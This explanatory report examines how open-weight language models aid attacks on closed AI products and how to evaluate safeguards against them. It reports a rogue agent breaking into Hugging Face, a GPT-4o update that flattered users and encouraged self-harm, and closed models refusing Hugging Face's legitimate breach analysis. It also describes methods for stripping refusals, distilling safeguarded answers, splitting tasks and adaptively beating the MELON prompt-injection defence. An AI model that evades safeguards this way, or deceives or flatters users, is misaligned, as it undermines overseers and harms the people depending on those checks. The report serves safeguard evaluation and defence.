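# How open-weight language models help attackers of deployed AI systems, and how to test safeguards against them

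## How open-weight models help someone attack a closed system

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model through a website or an app. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it in private and alter it.

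Someone who wants a company's guarded chatbot to do something its maker forbids can first practise on, or get help from, an unguarded open-weight model they have downloaded. The company has to use the same defence for every user. Anyone who runs a public AI product therefore needs to know how much open-weight models help attackers, and how to test a defence against attackers who have that help.

### The terms

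*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can switch off any filter that came with it and undo the refusals by further training. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual word for a model stripped of its refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

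A closed system is a deployed AI product that users reach only through its maker's app or programming interface. It usually has other parts besides the model, which may include filters on inputs and outputs, an account system, and staff who read the alerts. A safeguard is any measure in the system meant to stop misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three types by purpose. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the product, access safeguards keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the protection effective as new attacks appear.

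A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a system to give help that its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so its owner doesn't have to start again with each new question. Prompt injection is a different problem with a different victim. Here a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its own user. Picture a product page with invisible text telling any shopping assistant to recommend one brand of toaster. This works because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. (NIST's own name for the toaster case is "indirect" prompt injection, since it also uses the term for things users type themselves.)

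The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds within a stated number of tries. The rate means very little without that number. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and each try is independent, someone who tries once has a 10% chance of success, while someone who tries ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten answers to every test prompt and recorded both the average score, which they call the jailbreak's strength, and the best score, which they call its success. The best score should matter more to a defender worried about attackers who keep trying.

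An attacker with white-box access to a model can see its parameters and internal states, and so can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs. NIST uses the two terms slightly more broadly, for how much the attacker knows about the whole system, including its training data, and it allows for "gray-box" cases in between. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while the public has only black-box access to a closed system. Much of the worry about open models is that white-box access to one might make up for the lack of white-box access to a closed system.

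### When the users are strangers

A bank that gives an assistant to two hundred employees knows who they are and can call them in for a talk. The maker of a public product can't do this, because almost anyone can get an account, perhaps several. Users write their own inputs, so the maker can't count on seeing only the phrasings it prepared for. A user who is refused can try again within seconds, and one who succeeds can post the method for people who would never have found it themselves. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the cleverest person willing to publish, even if the average user is harmless.

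It is therefore easy to read too much into a good test result. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck than the testers could exploit, and that they describe the system only at the moment of the test. The AI Security Institute advises developers to begin by writing down what the safeguard must prevent and which threat actors they have in mind. That seems right, because showing that a safeguard stops a casual attacker is very different from showing that it stops a funded team with its own computers. Only the second is much evidence about attackers who make serious use of open models.

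### Four uses of an open model

An attacker can practise on an open model because it resembles the real target. The literature calls such a stand-in a surrogate. For example, a cookery assistant's maker might tell it to discuss only food. Someone who wants it to write a limerick about football could try phrasings on a similar open model with the same instruction, then try only the successful ones on the real assistant. If they work there too, the attack has transferred. Angell and colleagues describe a malicious user who prepares an exploit on an open surrogate and immediately applies it to a closed system. They also call transfer highly inconsistent and hard to predict, so a phrasing that works on the open model may well fail on the real assistant.

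An open model can also write the attacks. NIST describes a loop of three models in which an attacker model proposes an input, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacker model then revises its input, and the loop can repeat without human supervision. As a harmless example, suppose a chatbot is given a secret word and told not to reveal it. The attacker model asks a question, the judge checks whether the reply contains the word, and the attacker model uses the reply to write a trickier question. A closed model could also play the attacker, but it might refuse, and its maker could notice the activity. Attackers can avoid both problems by using an open model with its refusals removed.

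An attacker can also train an open model on a closed model's answers, a common technique called distillation. A hobbyist, for example, could train a small open model on a closed model's answers to a few thousand baking questions and get a decent baking assistant that runs at home. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a safeguarded closed model's answers to harmless questions, then tested them on hazardous tasks in a neighbouring field. The training closed roughly 40% of the gap between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. None of the requests was dangerous on its own, so a filter that judges requests one at a time had no reason to block any of them.

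The 40% figure was measured with particular models (Llama 3.3 70B trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old) and a grading method that relied on another language model. Training directly on harmful material also worked better than training on the harmless answers, so the safeguards still limited what an attacker could gain. But the basic finding is a problem for any defence that checks only outputs.

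An attacker can also make an open model a better stand-in for a target model by training it on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues did this with answers to harmless prompts, mixed with some of the open model's own refusals, and found that jailbreaks developed on the trained model transferred better to the target. Their targets were also open models, without the filters and account checks of a commercial product, so this is good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence about how well the attack would work on a real service.

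Finally, an attacker can leave the closed system alone and use an open model to do the job. The best-known recent case of this switch involves a victim of an attack. In July 2026 a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology broke into Hugging Face, which then wanted help analysing data from the breach. Leading American models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* recounts. An attacker could do the same, within the limits of what these models can do. On cyber tasks, open models lag four to seven months behind closed systems, according to the British tests in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

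### The early history of transfer

Attacks that carry over from one model to another predate chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied image classifiers. For an image x, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f give x + r a chosen wrong label. They always found one, often too small for a person to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

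Surprisingly, the altered images also fooled other networks. In one experiment, the researchers split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into halves and trained small networks on each half. Images altered to fool one network fooled it every time. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misread 26.2% of them. A network of the original design, trained on the other half, misread 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers amplified the alterations, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that strength still caused errors of under 3%. Even in this early work, transfer was partial and depended on how much the two networks had in common and how strongly the attacker altered the images.

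An attacker who wanted to exploit this still needed either the inside of the target or a large labelled dataset of their own. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did away with both requirements. Their attacker sees nothing but the label that the target gives to each input. The attacker starts with a handful of images, say ten of each digit, asks the target to label them, and trains a local copy on the answers. The attacker then makes new images from the old ones, gets those labelled too, and trains again. The rule for a new image is

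x′ = x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)])

where F is the local copy, Õ(x) is the label the target gave, and J_F(x)[Õ(x)] lists how strongly each pixel affects the copy's output for that label. The function sgn keeps only the direction of each effect, and λ sets the size of the step. In words: nudge the picture in the direction in which the answer is changing, because that is where the copy most needs to learn what the target does. The researchers had also tried asking about random noise, and the copy learned nothing useful from it.

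Once the copy is finished, the attacker has white-box access to a model that behaves like the target. Papernot and colleagues built adversarial examples on their copies and sent them to classifiers that three companies had trained and hosted for them. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to other kinds of target and showed that the copy need not use the same technique as the target. Neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, could each substitute for every technique studied except decision trees.

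Researchers later applied gradient-based attacks of this sort to language models, which is why NIST now treats open-weight models as a feasible route to attacks on closed systems. The percentages from the classifier experiments are not a reliable guide to how often jailbreaks will succeed, though. Those attacks only had to make a classifier choose a wrong label from a short list, whereas a jailbreak has to get a usable answer out of a system that may have several layers of defence, some of which the stand-in lacks.

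### What each side has

Papernot and colleagues also noticed in 2016 that an attacker who sends a great many queries to the target is easy to detect. A downloaded model removes much of that problem, because the attacker can practice on their own hardware, where no company keeps a log and a failed attempt carries no penalty. Each attempt takes only computing time, and The Decoder reports that open models run at a fraction of the cost of closed ones. Attackers also have their usual advantage over defenders. CBS News quotes Jim Nightingale, a researcher at the security firm Mindgard, as saying that "attackers only have to find one way in", while safeguards have to cover every possibility.

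That is true but slightly oversimplified. A weakness an attacker finds in a stand-in model may not exist in the real system. An attacker whose project needs fifty forbidden answers may get little use from one. The attacker also eventually has to send the attack to the live system, where the defender has advantages of its own.

The defender sees the live traffic. It can log requests, link odd behaviour across accounts, check identities, limit how many queries a user gets, and ban people. In a recent case covered by CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that were misusing Claude, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. NIST cautions that limits on queries and features can get in the way of legitimate users, which is why makers don't set them as strictly as possible.

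The defender can also change the system without telling anyone. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot recall. Nobody can take a downloaded practice model away from an attacker, but that model stays the same, while the target may change within a week.

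Defenders can download open models too, but people disagree about how much this offsets the advantage to attackers. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that open models expand defensive capability and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open models make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Hugging Face's experience supports the companies' argument, at least where closed models turn legitimate defenders away, but it doesn't show whether attackers gain more than defenders overall.

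How much the defender's advantages help depends on how the attacker uses the open model. If the open model writes attacks and tries them on the live product, the product's maker can see every failed draft. If the attacker trains the open model on the product's outputs, collecting the data takes a long run of innocent-looking requests, which someone might notice in bulk. If the attacker practises on the open model first, the maker sees only the finished attempts. If the attacker uses the open model instead of the product, the maker has no traffic to watch and no account to ban, however good its safeguards are.

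## Checking whether an attacker needs to break the safeguard at all

If a company's filter always stops its chatbot from explaining how to open a certain make of lock, but a free, downloadable model explains it just as well, the filter has protected very little. So the first step in judging a safeguard is to find out what an attacker could do with open models without breaking the safeguard. Its value lies only in preventing the additional help an attacker could get from the closed system by breaking it.

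To check whether an attacker needs to break the safeguard at all, the evaluator needs to score three setups on the same harmful tasks: the best open model with its refusals removed, an open model helped by the closed system's permitted answers, and the closed model with its safeguards switched off.

### How easily refusals come off

An open model's refusals are a poor guide to what an attacker can get out of it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open models in nine ways and checked whether they still refused harmful requests. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

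The researchers counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this condition, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59% before it was altered. A model this degraded will agree to any request but give almost no useful help, so an evaluator who looks only at refusals can easily overestimate what the attacker has gained.

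None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion parameters, while the best open models have hundreds of billions. The University of Waterloo's announcement of these results, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, nevertheless calls the 21 models leading and popular. In brief trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the altered versions scored between 0.86 and 0.93. There is therefore no sign that size protects a model, but there is little evidence on large models.

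Researchers have tried to build models whose refusals survive alteration. Five of the 21 models had such a defence, and it rarely helped. One defence, called TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering, and it lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended original. Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defences into three models themselves. None of the seven withstood the full-strength attack, though one cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, after some tuning, when they deliberately weakened the attack.

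Developers designed most of these defences to stop an attacker from training the model further. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether the attacker needs to train it at all. They used two cheap methods that involve no training, against TAR and a second defence, SEAM, which tries to make harmful training ruin the model. They report that attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. (One of the starting figures in their results is actually 29%.)

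The scoring behind the high end of that range favors the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions of the model answered it. In one test of SEAM, the full set answered 73% of requests, while a single version picked at random answered 4%. A single version that the researchers chose by testing it on other prompts answered 58%, and an attacker with a private copy has time to choose one the same way. The results for TAR are lower but less reliable, because two of the paper's tables give 33% and 77% for what seems to be the same test. All the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

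Most attackers won't need to do this work, because other people have done it and uploaded the results. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by the end of May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. CBS News puts the number above 8,000. Many of these are probably variants of the same few originals, and nobody knows how many people use them or for what. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in the same article that the job used to require a senior data scientist but can now be done with a $400 laptop. He must be referring to smaller models, because the strongest open models need data-centre chips, which an attacker would have to buy or rent.

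A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal when its refusals fail. WXXI News mentions early research in which a model trained this way gave harmful information about biological weapons less often. Neither of the two studies of defences tested this approach, so their results shouldn't count against it.

### Measuring what is left

Once the refusals are gone, only the model's own ability limits what the attacker can get from it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measure ability and refusals separately and then multiply them:

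effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of hazardous questions that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests that it agrees to answer. A model with 70% accuracy that complies with 10% of requests has an effective capability of 0.07 (0.70 × 0.10). If someone alters it so that it complies with 95%, its effective capability rises to 0.665, even though its accuracy is still 70%.

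Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to biology questions with Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference between the guarded and altered versions grew with model size, because the larger models had more biology knowledge. So a developer who finds that a small model is harmless without its refusals can't assume the same of a large one. But the accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through a project. The product is therefore a poor estimate of what a person could do with a model, though it is reasonable for comparing models.

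### How far open models lag behind

Researchers usually express the ability of open models as a lag, meaning how many months ago the best closed models were at the same level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the overall lag in May 2026 using an index that combines many benchmarks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at computer attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) in detail, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general and cyber ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a cyber estimate for the successor, GLM-5.3.

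| Who measured | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

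These figures agree fairly well, considering how different the tests are. AISI's short tasks are 70 separate exercises, and each model gets five attempts at each. On the simulated networks, a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders.

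Measuring the lag in months can understate the difference in ability. On a test of building working exploits for known software flaws, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. Mythos Preview appeared only about two months before GLM-5.2 but scored more than two and a half times as high, so a safeguard on it could still keep attackers from using a lot of ability that GLM-5.2 lacked. AISI says its own figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

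It is also hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 put it at 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, so by that measure open models have been catching up. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag on the general index has grown slightly since October 2025.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public tests and private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for. It concludes that public tests underestimate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, with the caveat that poor hosting of open models might exaggerate the difference. CAISI's results also suggest that public benchmarks favor open models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote, the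 model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

The general lag is only a starting point for evaluating a particular safeguard. An evaluator should judge a filter on chemistry answers against what open models can do in chemistry, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The evaluator should also tune the setup to get the most out of each open model, as a serious attacker would. AISI didn't do this and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models as a result.

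### GLM-5.2 and the problem of comparing refusals

The safety nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays SaferAI's findings from a TechCrunch report. SaferAI placed the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

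GLM-5.2's refusals apparently depend more on how a request sounds than on what someone could do with the answer. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a software exploit step by step without stating a bad intention. On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

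None of this makes much difference to an attacker with a downloaded copy, who can remove the remaining refusals too. For this reason, CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. Its capability scores also come from GLM-5.2 with the refusals still in place, so an evaluator who uses these scores may slightly underestimate what the model can do once the refusals are removed.

SaferAI's trouble with Claude affects the closed model's side of the comparison. Outsiders who try to measure the ability of a well-guarded closed model will often measure its safeguards instead. CAISI avoided this by testing versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Evaluators without that access will probably need the developer to supply the closed model's score.

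The baseline also changes when a stronger open model is released. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai released the weights under a permissive licence after tests with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The release made any estimate that used GLM-5.2 as the best available open model out of date.

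### Training on permitted answers

An evaluator who tests only the open model will still underestimate the attacker, because the closed system gives useful answers to harmless questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much those answers are worth when an attacker trains an open model on them. They used eight hazardous chemistry tasks and calculated the share of the gap that the training closed:

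share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the score of the open model with its refusals removed, F is the same model's score after the training, and S is the score of the closed model without its safeguards. Of the four open models they tried, the smallest recovered 24.7% of the gap and Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8%. They also trained the open models on chemistry textbooks and, separately, on answers that the open models had written themselves. Neither helped much, and both sometimes made the results worse, so the gain seems to have come from the closed model's answers.

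The attack was stronger when Llama 3.3 70B learned from Claude 4 Opus instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then recovered 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance, which the researchers still counted as 100%. On one task it reached about 180%, well beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Permitted answers from a new closed model can evidently bring an open model close to where closed models were less than a year earlier. These scores don't measure how close Llama came to Claude 4 Opus.

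More training data also helped, but some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples, while others were still improving at 10,000. The subject of the questions mattered a great deal. Questions from the closest harmless topic recovered 33.7% of the gap, biology questions recovered 16.9%, and questions from a different branch of chemistry recovered 11.2%. This is fairly good news for defenders, because they would only have to restrict or watch a narrow range of harmless requests, but doing so would presumably affect mostly students and working chemists.

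A system can do very well on a test that counts only jailbreaks and still help an attacker who asks harmless questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues studied a demonstration system whose classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless chemistry questions, and even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. They then switched to a different set of harmless questions and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the answers, which recovered 49.0% of the gap. Answers from a similar closed model without the classifiers recovered 47.2%. The classifiers therefore had no measurable effect on this attack, although they blocked many harmless questions.

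By this measure, refusing openly harmful requests still reduced the attacker's gain by about a third: Llama recovered 50.9% when trained on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 33.7% when trained on harmless answers in the same comparison.

These percentages depend on the grading method. When the researchers counted technical keywords instead of comparing procedures part by part, Llama's 38.8% became 61.5%. The comparison method is probably better, since it agreed with human experts 88% of the time, compared with 75% for keyword counting. But the comparison method caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted, and one mistake can ruin a procedure. The scores also cover only written instructions, and a novice with good instructions might still fail.

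### Splitting a task between models

An attacker can also use an open and a closed model together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an attacker with a strong model that refuses harmful work and a weak model that doesn't. Given a harmful task, the weak model comes up with related harmless tasks. The strong model solves them, and the weak model uses those solutions as examples when it attempts the harmful task.

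Researchers tested whether combining a weak model with a frontier model helps an attacker write malicious computer scripts and carry out simulated personalised manipulation. They compared two weak and three frontier models. Each weak model did best with a frontier model's help, and these combinations beat the frontier models working alone. Two models that each look safe separately can still be dangerous together, so testing the closed system by itself isn't enough to rule out misuse.

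Later results suggest that the gain from splitting varies by subject. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, found that splitting gave only modest gains on cyber questions and larger ones on biology questions. Their setting assumes that the attacker doesn't know the answer and needs the strong model to find it. As open models improve, attackers will need the strong model for fewer tasks and will have less reason to split them.

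Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that an attacker who splits tasks has to return to the closed system for every new project, while one who trains an open model on the closed system's answers needs access only while collecting them. After that, the attacker can work in private for as long as they like. Batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests, therefore has many chances to detect task splitting. It can detect answer collection only while it is happening, and banning the account later doesn't remove the trained model.

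### A worked example

Here are invented scores out of 100 on a set of harmful tasks. The right-hand column shows scores on the same tasks after a stronger open model comes out, while the closed model stays the same.

| | Today | After a new open release |
|---|---|---|
| Open model with refusals removed (W) | 30 | 60 |
| The same model trained on permitted answers (F) | 45 | 68 |
| Closed model without safeguards (S) | 80 | 80 |
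| Share of the gap recovered | 30% | 40% |
| Share the safeguard still protects | 70% | 60% |
| Points the safeguard still protects | 35 | 12 |

Today the full gap is 80 − 30 = 50 points. Training on permitted answers gives the attacker 45 − 30 = 15 of those points, or 30%. The safeguard can still protect the other 35 points, or 70%. After the new release, the gap is only 20 points, and training recovers 8 of them. The protected share falls from 70% to 60%, while the protected amount falls from 35 points to 12. Reporting only the share would make the safeguard look nearly as valuable as before, so it is better to report both.

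The attacker will choose whichever route works best. If splitting tasks scored 50 today, the evaluator should use 50 instead of 45, and the safeguard would protect 30 points. A perfect safeguard would protect the original 35 points, but the actual one may protect far fewer. For example, if a jailbreak scores 70 on the closed system, only 10 of those 35 points remain out of reach.

A difference in scores matters only if it changes what an attacker can do. Suppose a harmful project becomes feasible at a score of 65. Today the attacker has 45, so the safeguard blocks the project. After the new release the attacker has 68 and can carry it out. The safeguard still protects 12 points, but they no longer help prevent this project. A different project that needs a score of 75 remains out of reach. This is a good reason to set the threshold before looking at the scores, and to check individual tasks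 as well as the average, since an attacker may need only one of them.

### Is the safeguard still worth its cost?

When open models catch up, a safeguard becomes less useful, but honest users still run into refusals and the developer still pays for classifiers and staff. This is the basis of the marginal-risk argument, that a developer should count only the harm its own system adds to what people could do anyway. If anyone can download a model that does the same thing, refusing adds little safety and sends honest people elsewhere, as happened when American models refused to help Hugging Face after its breach.

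The argument works when open models match the protected ability, but it is easy to apply too early. A benchmark on which an open model equals a closed one may leave out the hardest parts of the harmful task. Open releases also usually match older closed models, so a safeguard on the newest model still protects abilities that open models don't yet have. AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders with access to the best closed systems some time to prepare. A four-month delay could be well worth having if people use it to fix things.

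Even when an open model is equally capable, the maker of a closed system can see and ban people who misuse it. Someone who has to switch to an open model escapes that oversight but needs hardware and some skill. Those requirements probably stop a few casual users and hardly any determined ones. Price won't stop determined users, since AISI estimated that a long network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices and about $85 with the comparable Claude models.

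If every developer drops a safeguard because someone else's model already lacks it, the most careless developer sets the standard for everyone. Dropping a closed model's safeguards can also raise the open-model baseline used to justify the decision, because the closed model's answers to harmful questions give attackers better material for training open models.

A more basic disagreement is whether open developers should raise that baseline at all. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replied in The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing refusals, worries more about power. He told NPR, in an interview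 carried by WXXI News, that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". Even if he is right about who should have these abilities, they are no less dangerous.

A developer who has done the measurements can decide how strict its safeguards should be without settling that dispute. If open models already do a task as well as the closed one, strict refusals add little protection, and the developer could loosen them while continuing to watch for misuse. Stricter controls are easier to justify when the closed model is well ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like this in computer security, where they require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration also helps with the indirect routes, because a company can give the harmless but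 valuable answers to chemists or security researchers without making those answers available to everyone.

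## Choosing the attacker to assume and fitting the attack to the defence

If a closed model is still much more capable than any model an attacker could download, its safeguard is worth testing. The evaluator must then decide which attackers the safeguard has to stop and what resources those attackers have.

### Writing a claim that a test could prove wrong

Companies usually write forbidden uses as rules for users, such as a ban on malicious cyber attacks. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers turn each rule into a requirement that their safeguards prevent the forbidden use. This makes the developer responsible for prevention, but nobody can test the requirement until the developer also specifies the attackers and assumptions, because a "user" could be anyone from a schoolchild to a foreign intelligence agency.

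Here is a vague claim next to a precise one, with invented numbers.

| What to specify | Vague claim | Precise claim |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | "Bad actors" | One person with no training in chemistry |
| Access | "Our AI" | Three ordinary paid accounts on the chat app |
| Knowledge of the defence | Not stated | Everything published about the filters |
| Offline computing | Not stated | Any open-weight model and $10,000 of rented computing |
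| Live query budget | Not stated | 5,000 requests over two weeks |
| Harm to prevent | "Misuse" | Useful answers to more than 5 of 100 test questions on chemical weapons |

An evaluator who stays within these limits and gets useful answers to six of the questions has disproved the precise claim. Nobody could disprove the vague claim, because the developer could always reply that the evaluator was unusually clever or that six answers don't amount to misuse.

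Offline computing and live queries need separate rows because an attacker can practise on open models without sending requests to the product. A developer who limits only the number of requests doesn't account for that practice.

Researchers also have to specify how attackers reach the model and what they may do with that access. The same model may have different safeguards in a chat app and on a business platform, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting on each major way of offering the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, lets black-box attackers revise their inputs and use stand-in models, but it rules out fine-tuning the target or writing the start of its answer. A developer whose product allows either of those would need a robustness claim that covers it.

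*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a full example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for an imaginary developer. The assumed attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer claims that its assistant won't raise the expected harm above a set threshold. The paper strictly defines a universal jailbreak as an easy procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unguarded model would give.

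Clymer and colleagues want the red team, the people who play the attackers, to be more competent on average than the novices they represent, with competitive resources and good incentives. If a weaker team failed to break the safeguard, the novices might still succeed. During the main test, the developer adds a time penalty each time it would have banned one of the team's accounts, because actual bans would waste the testers' time. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get round the identity checks.

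### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, because an army can change a key quickly but can't easily replace a whole system. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. For an AI product, it means testing the safeguard against an attacker who knows which filters the company uses, how it trained them and what they detect.

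In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much keeping its design secret helped MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs an assistant twice, first on the user's request and then on a harmless request to summarise the material it collected. If the assistant takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. Attacks written without knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers assumed an attacker who knew exactly how MELON worked, the language model writing the attacks soon found hidden instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

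Secrecy therefore helped MELON a little, but the developer of a public product can't count on it, because employees leave, researchers publish papers and users share what they find.

Open models strengthen the case for Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker with only a rough idea of a defence can build several versions of it on their own computers and keep the attacks that beat them all. The guess doesn't have to be very good, because filters can be similar to one another. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers of the same basic design. An attacker can also give an open model a published description of a defence and privately ask it for ways round that defence.

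The principle still lets a company keep some secrets, such as a randomly chosen test phrase, as long as it can replace them when they leak. The evaluator should list these secrets in the claim so that everyone knows what the safeguard depends on.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

A static test replays known attacks, usually ones that worked on an older model. Developers often train their defences on the same kind of attack, so a good score may only show that the defence blocks attacks like those it was trained on. Real attackers aren't limited to these. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

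An adaptive attack repeats four steps. Suppose someone wants a cookery assistant to write about football. They propose twenty phrasings, score each reply by how close it came to football, select the best few phrasings, and update their method based on what worked. Repeating these steps tends to find whatever the particular defence overlooks, which a static test can't do.

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, used four families of attack that fit this loop:

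- Gradient attacks use white-box access to calculate which changes to the wording should raise the score. They are still unreliable on language models, because text changes in whole words and a small change can have unpredictable effects.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write better attacks, by rewarding it for each one according to its score.
- Search attacks keep a pool of promising attacks and ask a language model to vary them, much as a breeder works with the best plants.
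- Human attackers rely on their own ingenuity. The researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

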